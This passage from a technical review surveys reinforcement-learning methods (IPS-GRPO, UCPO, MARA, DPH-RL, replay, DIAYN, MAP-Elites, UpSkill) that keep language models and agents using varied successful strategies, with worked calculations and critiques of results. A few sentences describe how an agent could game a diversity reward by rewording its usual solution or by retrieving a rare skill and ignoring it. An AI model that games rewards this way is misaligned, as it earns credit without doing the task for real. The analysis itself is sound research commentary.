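One of the paper's tests suggests that the full correction can be too strong. With groups of eight, raising *ε* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the maximum reward for an outcome that appears once from 8 to 5. In the example, A's advantage would then be −0.02, close to neutral. On a causal reasoning task, the higher *ε* raised the share of valid answers that the model found from 27.5% to 42.0%. With groups of 32, it lowered the share from 35.3% to 25.6%, so the best setting is hard to predict.

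In the softmax model, the expected update becomes

change in logit *i* = step size × (*rᵢ* − *pᵢ* × sum of all the outcomes' rewards)

For the earlier policy, whose working strategies have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, a step size of 1 gives changes of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.85. The rarest strategy now gains the most, whereas it gained the least under the ordinary update. The updates stop when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so if all successes score 1, the policy ends up using them equally often.

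Proportional use is less attractive when rewards can be fractions. On WebShop, a purchase with a reward of 3/4 would be three-quarters as likely as a perfect one. Near misses usually far outnumber perfect purchases, so they could make up most of the agent's attempts. A designer could avoid this by setting every reward below 1 to zero.

The best evidence for IPS-GRPO comes from HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. Replacing GRPO with IPS-GRPO raised the share of those answers that a model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean programs.

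IPS-GRPO's results in drug design are harder to interpret because the baseline that Sinha and colleagues used seems to have been unusually weak. With a budget of 5,000 evaluations on a task called ALL-AMIDE, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-scoring molecules, while the baseline, an established method called REINVENT, found one. GX-Chen and colleagues, who adapted a task of the same name from the same source, report that REINVENT found its first 100 such molecules within about 1,400 evaluations.

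### Moving credit between successes

Lochab and colleagues propose a gentler method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). It adds a penalty for uneven use of correct answers to the objective:

objective = ln *Z* − *τ* × KL(even use of the correct answers ‖ the policy's use of them)

*Z* is the probability of success, and *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. In training, UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO would give to the *n* successes in a group and divides it again. Success *i* receives the fraction

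*wᵢ* = (1 − *τ*) / *n* + *τ* × (1/*πᵢ*) / (sum of 1/*π* over the *n* successes)

where *πᵢ* is the policy's probability of producing that answer. Suppose A's answer is five times as likely as B's and *τ* is 0.2. In the group of eight, each success with A gets an advantage of +0.53, the success with B gets +0.81, and each failure still gets −1.73. No success gets a negative advantage for any *τ* up to 1, so UCPO avoids the main drawback of IPS-GRPO.

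But the gentler correction may not be enough to stop collapse. Lochab and colleagues prove that their objective has a unique optimum, where all the correct answers are used equally, but their training update scales the new weights by GRPO's advantage. In the softmax model, this multiplies the drift towards A by 1 − *τ*, which slows it but doesn't reverse it. With *τ* at 0.2, A's five successes still receive a combined advantage of 2.66, compared with 0.81 for B. When every rollout succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the penalty has no effect, although the exact gradient of the objective would still favour equal use.

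On five mathematics benchmarks, UCPO raised average pass@64 over GRPO by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Average success on a single attempt fell by two points for the smallest model and barely changed for the others. The largest gain on any one benchmark, from 43% to 57% on the AIME 2024 competition, amounts to four of 30 problems. UCPO beat the best rival method for preserving diversity by at most 0.8 points in average pass@64.

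Lochab and colleagues also measured what share of a correct solution's mathematical expressions didn't appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 with UCPO and 0.182 with GRPO. This is some evidence that UCPO produces more varied reasoning, though solutions with different equations can use the same strategy.

### What even use protects against

Lochab and colleagues justify using all correct strategies equally often with a theorem about robustness. Suppose a change in the environment disables some correct strategies, up to a fixed number, and nobody knows in advance which ones. They prove that the policy with the highest guaranteed success rate divides its probability evenly among all the correct strategies.

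The guarantee concerns the worst case. The next table shows the effect of disabling one of an agent's three strategies. Before the change, the agent always succeeded, whichever strategy it chose. It doesn't notice the change and keeps choosing as before. The averages assume that each strategy is equally likely to be disabled.

| Shares of A, B and C | One attempt, worst case | One attempt, average | Four attempts, average |
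|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| 67%, 22%, 11% | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 67% | 67% | 99% |

When an agent has only one attempt, using its strategies equally often improves the worst case but not the average. The agent would do better on average by sticking to its usual strategy if that strategy is also the least likely to break. Equal use raises the average only when the agent can try again, because its attempts then don't all depend on the same strategy.

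### Adjusting rewards by the starting model

GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of rarer strategies just enough to make all the good strategies equally likely in the ideal solution of training with a KL penalty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks as an anchor the good answer in the batch that the starting model was most likely to give. Every answer whose reward reaches a chosen threshold then gets

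adjusted reward = anchor's reward + *β* × ln(starting probability of the anchor / starting probability of the answer)

If A, B and C start in the ratio 6:2:1 and *β* is 0.001, their rewards become 1, 1.0011 and 1.0018.

Such small adjustments have little effect on any single update. In the group of eight, B's advantage would exceed A's by less than 0.003. At this penalty strength, MARA changes where training would end if it ran to completion, but does little about the feedback loop during training. A larger *β* increases the adjustment but also makes it harder for the policy to move away from the starting model's failures.

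MARA helped in practice. When the task was to output 1 or 2 at random, nearly all the ordinary runs had settled on one number, but many MARA runs produced both about equally often. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 functionally distinct answers, depending on the form of the KL penalty, compared with 3.9 for the same algorithm without MARA. A measure based on embeddings showed no clear improvement.

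On two drug-design tasks, MARA raised the number of high-scoring molecules by about 4% at the lower of two score thresholds, from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 5,433 to 5,635. On the first task, the number of groups of substantially different molecules fell from 67 to 59. MARA can therefore produce more distinct answers without covering a wider range.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

A KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The reverse form averages over the trained policy's answers and gives little weight to answers the policy has dropped. The forward form averages over the reference distribution's answers, so it becomes large if the policy stops giving answers that were common in that distribution. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering". These names suggest that switching to forward KL would prevent collapse.

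Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make this case in *The Choice of Divergence*. In their experiments, models trained with the reverse KL penalty, or with no penalty, could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Their method, DPH-RL, first tests the starting model on every training problem. On problems the model already solves almost every time, training applies only a penalty, either forward KL or the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. On all other problems, the model learns from the reward with no penalty.

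DPH-RL estimates the forward penalty from one stored answer per problem, which the starting model wrote before training. Minimising the penalty makes that answer more likely, so the method amounts to rehearsing the starting model's correct answers. DPH-RL beat GRPO on single attempts and pass@k in mathematics and database queries. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's direction, because DPH-RL also changes which problems the penalty applies to.

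GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook labels are misleading here. The labels describe what happens when a model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks by minimising either form. They also derive the ideal solution for a forward penalty:

best *π*(*y*) = *β* × starting *π*(*y*) / (*Λ* − *r*(*y*))

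*Λ* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two strategies with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value. The same is true with a reverse penalty, so neither direction of the penalty favours the rarer of two equally good strategies.

When rewards are unequal, the policy concentrates much less on the better strategy under the forward penalty than under the reverse penalty. If *β* is 0.001 and two strategies start out equally likely but have rewards that differ by 0.1, the forward penalty makes the better one about 200 times as likely as the other, while the reverse penalty makes it more than 10^43 times as likely. Only the forward penalty would leave the weaker strategy common enough to appear in training.

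The direction of the KL penalty also matters during training. In the softmax model, the forward penalty raises the logit of a nearly vanished strategy in proportion to *β* and the strategy's initial share, whereas the reverse penalty barely affects it. So DPH-RL's argument for using forward KL to keep strategies from disappearing is sound, but GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL won't make the agent use them equally often.

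Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also attribute mode collapse to reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, gives each rollout in a group a target share proportional to exp(reward/*α*), where a smaller *α* favours high rewards more strongly. It computes the policy's shares from each rollout's average log-probability per token. It then adds the mean squared difference between the policy's shares and the target shares to GRPO's loss.

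With *α* at 1, each of the six successes in the group of eight has a target share of 14.8%, and each failure has 5.5%. A's five rollouts together have a target share of 74%, so DMPO evens out rollouts rather than strategies. Squared error also stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, so DMPO's results provide little evidence about how forward KL compares with reverse KL, even though the paper presents the method as an approximation to forward KL.

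On hard optimisation problems such as finding short routes, DMPO's solutions scored 43.9% for closeness to the best known solution, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. More exploration could explain this gain, but the score measures the quality of solutions, not how many different ones the model can produce.

### Replaying one example of each strategy

All the methods so far except DPH-RL act only on answers that the current policy produces, so they can't help a strategy that has stopped appearing. d'Aliberti and colleagues leave the reward alone and store successes instead. For each training problem, their method keeps the first correct answer it finds for each strategy, up to 16 strategies. At every update it takes the stored answers to one problem and trains the model to make them more likely:

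replay loss = −average over stored strategies of (ln *π*(stored answer) / its length in tokens)

Replay gives a strategy that the model found once as much weight as one it found a thousand times. In the softmax model with *k* stored strategies, replay changes a strategy's logit in proportion to 1/*k* − *p*, where *p* is the strategy's current probability. A strategy with a probability near zero therefore still gets a substantial boost, while one with a probability above 1/*k* loses some, much as it would under IPS-GRPO. Replay can preserve only strategies that ordinary sampling has already found.

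Re:Dr adds replay to Dr. GRPO, and Re:Max adds it to MaxRL, the objective that gives successes more weight when few rollouts succeed. MaxRL doesn't distinguish between strategies, and in the group of eight it would give every success the same advantage of +0.33. The next table shows the average effect of replay on ModeBench, with PCMD as the chance that two correct answers use different strategies:

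| Model | Pass@8, replay added to Dr. GRPO | PCMD | Pass@8, replay added to MaxRL | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | +34 points | +0.29 | +31 points | +0.30 |
| 1 billion | +44 points | +0.27 | +13 points | +0.05 |
| 3 billion | +28 points | +0.13 | +15 points | +0.09 |

The gains in pass@8 are large partly because training without replay often produced poor results. In a single run per domain with a 7-billion-parameter model, MaxRL solved none of the equation problems by the end of training, although the untrained model had solved 23% of them within eight attempts. Re:Max reached 74%. On PantryPlan, where MaxRL hadn't collapsed in this way, replay made little difference.

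Control experiments help explain why replay works. In one, the model replayed each strategy in proportion to how often it had found it. Compared with this, weighting strategies equally produced 0.32 more strategies beyond the first per problem in eight attempts, with no detectable change in accuracy, so balancing the strategies does matter. In another experiment, the model stored only one success per problem and still achieved 58% of Re:Dr's gain in PCMD, so more than half of that gain came from rehearsing any success at all.

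The third control used a KL penalty towards the starting model instead of replay. With a strong penalty on PantryPlan, the model scored higher than Re:Dr on PCMD (0.93 against 0.56) and pass@8 (83% against 80%), because the starting model was already varied there. On the equation problems, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 21%, compared with 82% for Re:Dr. A penalty towards the starting model is therefore a reasonable choice when that model is already varied and fairly accurate.

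### Comparisons on the authors' own benchmark

d'Aliberti and colleagues also ran several rival methods on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. GAPO gives more weight to correct rollouts whose strategy is rare in the group, as IPS-GRPO does. SetPO rewards each rollout for how much it adds to the variety of meanings in the group. Compared with Dr. GRPO, Re:Max raised average PCMD by 0.32, GAPO by 0.23 and SetPO by 0.07. UCPO raised it by at most 0.02, which fits a method that slows the drift without reversing it.

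Some gains differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. GAPO raised PCMD on PantryPlan by 0.65, more than any other method did. SetPO raised pass@8 on the Python problems from 34% to 83%. GAPO and SetPO do best on some tasks, but Re:Max improves both accuracy and variety more consistently.

These results come from researchers who designed both the benchmark and the winning method. The two fit well because ModeBench's checker labels every correct answer with its strategy, which is the information replay requires. UCPO uses no such labels, and Lochab and colleagues developed it for long mathematical solutions and larger models. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the rival methods for ModeBench, and they did not test IPS-GRPO, MARA or DMPO.

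Some of their other checks make the advantage more credible. When they tuned Dr. GRPO's settings for accuracy on two of the tasks, Re:Dr's PCMD was still higher by 0.71 and 0.47. Giving Dr. GRPO 50% more rollouts didn't close the gap, though replay increased total running time by only about 1%. They also released the benchmark, code and trained models, so developers of rival methods can tune their own entries.

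Results outside ModeBench are more modest. Re:Dr had a higher pass@32 than Dr. GRPO on each of six standard mathematics tests, but Re:Max and MaxRL were about level on the four tests used to compare them. On these tests, all routes to the right answer count as one strategy, so replay stores only one example per problem. On programming problems written by people, replay raised the share of correct rollouts during training by 1.4 percentage points.

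### Taking an option away

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested directly whether varied answers are useful when circumstances change. They took answers that a model had already given, removed one option from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. To separate variety from accuracy, they compared models on sets of four correct answers. The table shows how much more often at least one of the four survived with replay than without it:

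| Domain | Re:Dr, one option removed | Re:Max, one option removed | Re:Max, two options removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | +19.7 points | +11.0 | +12.5 |
| Countdown | +9.6 | +0.1 | −4.9 |
| Python | +7.7 | +5.7 | +8.2 |
| MathIR | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| PantryPlan | +9.8 | +6.6 | +4.9 |

The results broadly fit the calculation for four attempts, in which choosing strategies more evenly improves the average chance of survival. Gains were almost zero on MathIR, where even the models trained with replay nearly always used one strategy.

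In a second test, the researchers started from any eight answers, including wrong ones, and allowed up to eight more attempts if none survived. Re:Dr's solve rate on the altered MathIR problems was then 21 percentage points higher than Dr. GRPO's. Variety made almost no difference to MathIR in the first test, so most of that gain must come from higher accuracy.

### Deciding when two solutions differ

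These methods differ in what they give equal credit to. UCPO and MARA use the probability of the exact text, so an unusual wording of the microwave route can get as much extra credit as a new route. In a long solution, small differences in wording add up to large differences in probability. If one of six correct solutions is a million times less likely than the others, UCPO's formula gives it nearly all the credit that the penalty moves.

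IPS-GRPO, GAPO and Re:Max avoid this by counting outcomes or strategies, which someone must first define. In their grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues defined outcomes by end point, without regard to the path taken. IPS-GRPO kept the policy reaching both end points, but the policy still settled on a few of the paths to each.

For tasks without an exact rule, d'Aliberti and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether two solutions differ. Its errors would then affect training as well as measurement. If the judge treated rewordings as new strategies, the agent could earn extra credit by rewording its usual solution. If it treated different strategies as the same, training would not reward the agent for keeping both.

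### From strategies to stored skills

None of these papers tests its method on an agent with a skill library. Using the identifier of the selected skill as the label would fail if the library contained near-duplicates. Suppose five of eight rollouts succeed, each with a different rewording of the microwave skill, one succeeds with another method, and two fail. Each successful skill appears once, so IPS-GRPO scales every success to 8. After standardisation, all six successes get an advantage of +0.58, exactly as in plain GRPO. The system would need to group skills by strategy before counting them.

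Even with a good grouping, an agent could earn extra credit by retrieving a rarely used skill and ignoring it, so the label should come from the agent's actions.

Frequencies also have to be counted over rollouts on the same task, or training would penalise a heating skill just because heating tasks are common. Each GRPO group already consists of attempts at one task, so frequencies can be counted within a group.

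Unlike the answers in these benchmarks, agents' strategies also differ in reliability. Suppose the countertop route always succeeds and the drawer route succeeds half the time. If IPS-GRPO divides by each route's share of all attempts, the softmax model settles at two countertop attempts for every drawer attempt and succeeds 83% of the time. If it divides by each route's share of successful attempts, the two routes become equally common and success falls to 75%. An agent that always used the countertop would never fail. A designer could limit this loss by giving extra credit only to strategies that succeed almost as often as the best one.

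Scaling could also help when several rollouts propose the same new skill and each copy receives full credit. Suppose seven rollouts propose the lamp skill, which adds 0.08 to the success rate, and one proposes a different skill that adds 0.04. Dividing each rollout's reward by its skill's frequency gives the seven copies a combined reward of 0.64 and the other skill 0.32, in proportion to what each skill adds. But each copy's reward is then below the group's average, so training would discourage the agent from proposing the more valuable skill.

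Replay would avoid that problem. For each training task, a system could keep one successful rollout per strategy and train the policy on them equally often. Each stored rollout would include the skill text from the agent's prompt, so the system would have to update or discard rollouts when it revised or removed those skills. Otherwise the policy would keep learning to follow advice it can no longer retrieve.

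## Rewarding skills for being different from one another

Frequency-based credit and replay protect variety among successes. Earlier research on simulated robots instead rewarded an agent for behaving in varied ways, without giving it any task. In that work, a "skill" is a behaviour the policy performs when it receives a particular label, not a text in a library.

### Reward for being recognisable

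Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which repeats four steps:

1. The system draws a label *z* at random, with the same probability for every label.
2. The policy sees the label along with the current state, and acts for a whole episode.
3. A classifier guesses the label from each state the agent visits.
4. The agent earns more reward the more confident the classifier is in the right label, and the classifier trains on the same states to guess better.

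The reward in state *s* is

reward = ln *q*(*z*|*s*) − ln *p*(*z*)

where *q*(*z*|*s*) is the probability the classifier gives to the true label and *p*(*z*) is the probability of drawing it. With ten labels, *p*(*z*) is 0.1:

| Classifier's probability for the true label | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.69 |
| 0.10 (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 |

DIAYN's classifier is given states rather than actions, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing in the environment. DIAYN also rewards skills for acting randomly, which pushes them apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another skill's states will wander into them and lose reward.

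A simulated running robot trained without any task reward learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. Some of a hopping robot's skills scored at least 1,000 on the standard hopping benchmark, where agents trained on the benchmark's own reward reach 1,000 to 3,000. Other skills made the robot fall over immediately.

### When recognisable skills get all the practice

An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learns how often to draw each label. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by adding a learned distribution to DIAYN. Their update makes *p*(*z*) proportional to exp(average of ln *q*(*z*|*s*)), so skills that are easier to recognise are drawn more often.

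Suppose the classifier gives the true label a typical probability of 0.9 for nine skills and 0.3 for the tenth. After one update, the system draws each of the nine 10.7% of the time and the tenth only 3.6%, so the tenth gets a third as much practice as each of the others. The classifier also gets fewer examples of the tenth skill and becomes less likely to predict it, which lowers its share again. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the "Matthew Effect", after the saying that the rich get richer. A skill library ranked by utility has the same problem.

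When 50 skills are sampled from a fixed, even distribution, the effective number of skills stays at 50. Eysenbach and colleagues report that this number fell by a factor of ten when the system learned the distribution. They give that figure for three environments together, but in the plot's caption they mention a large fall in only two, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, each run with three random seeds. For the third environment, the running robot, they write in the main text that the system soon sampled only "a handful of skills" from the learned distribution.

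The loss mattered in a later test, in which the agent had to pick the skill that best matched a recorded movement. Across 600 such tasks, 50 skills with a fixed distribution came closer to the recordings than either 50 skills with a learned distribution or a set of only five skills.

Fixing the distribution guarantees the skills equal practice only during this first stage. A second policy, trained with the task reward, then chooses among the finished skills to solve a task. The paper reports that policy's scores, which don't show how many skills it kept using.

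### Options that last one step

Options, an older form of reusable behaviour, collapse in a different way. An option combines a policy with a rule for when to stop, and a higher-level policy chooses the next option. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) describes how to learn the options' policies and stopping rules together from the task reward. But *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that such options "tend to disappear", because an agent can always reach the best possible reward by choosing single actions, and nothing in the reward favours options that last several steps.

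*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a deliberation cost for stopping, so that another option has to be better by some margin before the agent switches. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several such costs in a grid of four connected rooms. Each agent had four options, and the results average ten seeds:

| Cost of stopping an option | Steps per option | Switches to a different option | Steps to the goal |
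|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 7.4 | 26.6 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 33.0 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 30.2 |
| Shrinks the longer the option lasts | 27.3 | 1.0 | 68.7 |
| Value gap | 3.0 | 5.0 | 19.1 |

Every version reached the goal in every test episode, so the success rate alone would not have shown the collapse in the first row. The fourth version had the opposite fault. Its agents stayed with one option for so long that they took more than twice as many steps as agents with no cost.

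Ammoura and colleagues use the value gap in the last row. The penalty for stopping the current option is its value minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the current option is worth 0.80 and the best alternative 0.75, the penalty is 0.05. If the alternative rises to 0.85, the penalty is zero. The system has to fit the penalty to this gap as a separate target, because any penalty lowers the agent's total reward, and a system that adjusted the penalty to maximise that total would set it to zero. The same would happen to a diversity penalty whose strength the agent could learn.

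In a second environment, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, the researchers moved the goal after 250 episodes. Agents with the value-gap cost succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one, though results varied widely between seeds. Ammoura and colleagues note that their results in the four rooms don't show that the options specialise. Four identical options that each lasted 20 steps would also count as persistent.

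### Different but useless

With ten labels, DIAYN's reward can't exceed 2.30 per step, and the agent earns that maximum as soon as the classifier is certain of the label. Ten skills that stop at spots a few centimetres apart can therefore earn as much as ten that cross the room in different directions. Eysenbach and colleagues recognise this problem and rely on the reward for random actions to spread the skills out. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues that the problem is worse for bodies with many joints, which can move in countless ways that are easy to tell apart but serve no purpose.

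One remedy is to limit which differences between skills are rewarded. In one experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the classifier only the position of a four-legged robot's centre of mass, so it could no longer tell skills apart by how the robot twitched its legs. The robot then did better on a navigation task.

METRA, a method from 2023, rewards distance covered. It learns a map of the states on which one step can move the agent by at most one unit, and gives each skill a direction *z* on that map:

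reward = (position on the map after the step − position before it) · *z*

A skill that ends one step from its starting point can earn at most 1, while one that ends 20 steps away can earn up to 20. This removes the incentive for tiny differences, but a household agent could still earn a high reward by walking to the far end of the house without touching a plate. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) aims for skills that each control one feature of the environment with few side effects, such as making coffee or making toast.

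Other designs use an external source to define which skills are useful. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) trains the agent to imitate example movements while it discovers new ones. The game-guided method has agents compete in a game that determines which behaviours are useful, while the recognisability reward keeps those behaviours distinct.

SMERL, from 2020, makes the reward for difference depend on success. If an attempt's task reward is within a set margin of the best achievable, the agent also earns *α* times a recognisability reward like DIAYN's. Otherwise it earns only the task reward. The next table applies the three rewards to the plate task, with ten labels and *α* = 0.2:

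| What the ten skills do | Outcome reward | DIAYN | SMERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat the plate by the same route | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Each stands at a different cabinet and ignores the plate | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Each heats the plate by a different route | 1 | 1.15 | 1.23 |

(The DIAYN column gives the average per step, and SMERL's bonus uses that average once per attempt. In the last row, the classifier is certain in half the states and can only guess in the other half, because every route passes through the microwave.)

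The outcome reward can't distinguish the first row from the last, so the agent can drift towards a single useful route. DIAYN ranks the useless skills highest, because strategies for the same task have to share some states, and the agent earns nothing for being recognisable in those states. SMERL ranks the rows correctly, but it doesn't reward difference until the agent can already succeed. It therefore doesn't help the agent find its first success on a hard task, even though varied attempts might lead to one.

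### Strategy labels in a language model

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, brought the DIAYN idea to language models. Each prompt starts with a label, such as "Strategy 3", and the model earns the usual reward for a correct answer plus a reward for responses that fit that label better than the others. This second reward adds up, over every token in the response,

ln (probability of the token with this label / average probability over all five labels)

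The UpSkill study trained three models on 2,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The table gives success on one attempt and within five, using the best reported run of each kind. UpSkill's five attempts use one label each.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | UpSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 53.4%, 86.0% | 58.5%, 89.8% | 64.7%, 93.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 77.0%, 90.4% | 84.2%, 93.2% | 78.0%, 94.0% |
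| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 31.2%, 70.4% | 36.2%, 75.6% | 20.4%, 60.6% |

The results for the larger Qwen model are good. Llama gains only four problems out of 500 within five attempts, and its single-attempt success rate is six points below that of the best GRPO run, despite the abstract's claim that UpSkill doesn't harm single attempts. Training was also fragile. Only five of the 12 runs with the label reward met the researchers' conditions for inclusion. In a common failure, the model learned a different kind of "gibberish" for each label.

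Even the successful runs offer little evidence of different strategies. One Qwen model distinguished its labels by answering in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax. The paper's full example compares responses to a laundry problem under two labels. Both responses divide 400 by 4, halve 400 and subtract, and they differ only in presentation.

The reward may encourage this. The mutual information between a response and five equally likely labels can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61, but the reward averaged about 8 late in two of the three successful runs with the larger Qwen model. In the third, whose results are in the table, it averaged only 0.43. The reward can exceed the limit because it compares every token with an equally weighted average over the labels, even when earlier tokens have already made the label obvious. A response can therefore keep earning reward by being distinctive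 at every word. Shah and colleagues also tried a version based on embeddings of whole responses, which should favour differences in meaning, but it often made training unstable.

In a small arithmetic game where each answer is a three-token expression, the labels produced different methods. One label, for example, led to division and remainders with large numbers. With so few tokens, the model could hardly make its answers distinctive without changing the calculation. Success within five attempts rose from 79% to 90%, but success on one attempt fell from 79% to 39%.

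In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) use labels to describe the variety already present in a model's responses. They train a router to choose a label and a generator to write the response, while keeping the overall mix of responses close to the original model's. On artificial tasks with several known strategies, the labels matched those strategies. This approach can make a rare strategy easy to request, but it isn't meant to create new ones.

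### One winner per cell

Quality-diversity search limits which solutions compete with one another instead of rewarding them for being different. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into a grid by chosen features and keeps the best one in each cell. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes the procedure as picking a stored solution, changing it, finding the cell where the result belongs, and storing the result if that cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.

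For the plate task, each cell could be a place where the agent searches first, and the best solution could be the shortest. Suppose the archive holds a six-step countertop route and a nine-step drawer route. An eight-step drawer route would replace the nine-step one. A seven-step countertop route would be rejected, although it is shorter than either drawer route. The archive keeps a drawer route because it compares each route only with others in the same cell.

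The grid preserves only the differences its designer chose. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes the observations and reward functions for training other agents. The grid sorts these designs by the number of observed values and the complexity of the reward code. A run of 30 candidates typically fills 15 to 20 cells, which keeps the search from refining one design repeatedly. But two designs of different sizes could use the same idea.

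An archive can also grow without becoming more varied. *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, uses a language model to check whether each new entry differs from its nearest neighbours. The archive grew throughout the run, but its measured diversity changed little after about 100 evaluations. The paper suggests that new entries were distinct but lay within the range the archive already covered.

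*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses such an archive to preserve a language model's strategies for turning questions into database queries during GRPO. Before training, the original model writes some correct queries, and a second model labels each query's approach. The system then picks an approach that the archive lacks and asks the original model to write a query that way. Each cell keeps the shortest correct query. This search more than doubled the number of filled cells, so it found strategies that ordinary sampling had missed. During GRPO, the model also trains on the archived queries, with a weight of 5%.

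The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a dataset called BIRD and tested it with 128 attempts per question:

| Test set | Measure | EliteReplay | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Solved at least once | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| BIRD | Distinct correct strategies per question | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Spider (new databases) | Solved at least once | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Spider | Distinct correct strategies per question | 9.4 | 5.3 |

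On BIRD, the two methods solve almost the same share of questions, but EliteReplay finds about 50% more ways to solve them. It also kept 62% of the original model's correct strategies, compared with at most 39% for the other methods. Even with no training, a strategy that appeared once in the original 128 attempts would have only about a 63% chance of reappearing, so 62% is a better result than it sounds. But the strategy labels come from the structure of the query, so two ways of writing the same logic may count as two strategies.

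A test on ambiguous questions is more convincing because the alternatives have different meanings. For example, "employees of a department" can mean current employees or everyone who has ever worked there. EliteReplay covered both meanings for 27.0% of the questions, compared with 14.2% for the best competing method. The untrained model covered both for 37.0%, so training still removed some useful variety.

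### Agents and skill libraries

The method that Fu and colleagues tested on ALFWorld directly rewards differences between rollouts. Each rollout's credit is its average distance from the others in its group, measured, for example, by comparing the places they visited. The method standardises these credits within the group, multiplies them by a weight, and adds them to the advantage.

Suppose seven of eight rollouts take one route and the eighth takes another. With a weight of 0.3, the eighth gains 0.79 and each of the others loses 0.11. Standardising removes the size of the difference, so a rollout that differs only slightly from seven identical ones gains the same 0.79. This credit can restore variety even when all eight succeed and outcomes alone give no update. If all eight fail, the credit reinforces the unusual failure. Fu and colleagues place their method in the tradition of combining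 diversity with quality constraints, but unlike SMERL, it doesn't require an attempt to succeed before giving it credit.

The method found different routes. For "put a spraybottle in cabinet", the ordinary agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the agent trained for varied locations used three routes and succeeded every time. Success also depended on what was varied, and rewarding differences in the mix of action types lowered it from 91.6% to 86.8% with the same distance measure.

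Fu and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful, on 15 tasks that each had two verified solutions in different places. When they made one of the places unavailable, the varied agent succeeded 85.4% of the time and the ordinary agent 77.9%. Without any disruption, the varied agent did slightly worse, at 97.5% against 99.2%. This is direct evidence that variety can help an agent when its environment changes, although the tasks favour an agent that knows several routes and each result comes from a single training run.

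Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, reward difference only among successes. They return to a decision point in a successful attempt, have a much larger model propose other actions, and play each one to the end. Training then favours successful actions over failed ones and sets a target for how often to use each success:

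target share of an action ∝ (its share in the reference model)^0.5

If three successful actions start with shares of 67%, 22% and 11%, their target shares are about 50%, 29% and 21%. An exponent of 1 would keep the original shares, and an exponent of 0 would make them equal.

Of the training methods compared on WebShop and two sets of grid-world tasks, this one succeeded most often and had the widest coverage of successful strategies with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The coverage score counts distinct successful strategies per valid attempt, so it also rises as the model becomes more reliable. Branching at decision points also spread the comparisons through the task. When attempts were sampled separately, 79% of the comparisons fell in the first fifth of the attempt, whereas with branching 56% fell in the second half.

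A designer can ask for difference when the agent writes a skill or when the system chooses which skills to keep. *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information* (2026) does so at the writing stage. Its ALFWorld prompt tells the model that writes skills to take the agent's general guidance as given and look for an additional insight in the rollouts. *SkillBrew* does so at the selection stage, by generating several edited versions of the library and comparing them on usefulness, diversity and coverage together. This kind of comparison normally rejects a version only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. An unusual skill that never helps could therefore survive, because it raises diversity without lowering usefulness. The coverage measure gives some protection, since a skill that the agent never retrieves reduces the share of the library in use.
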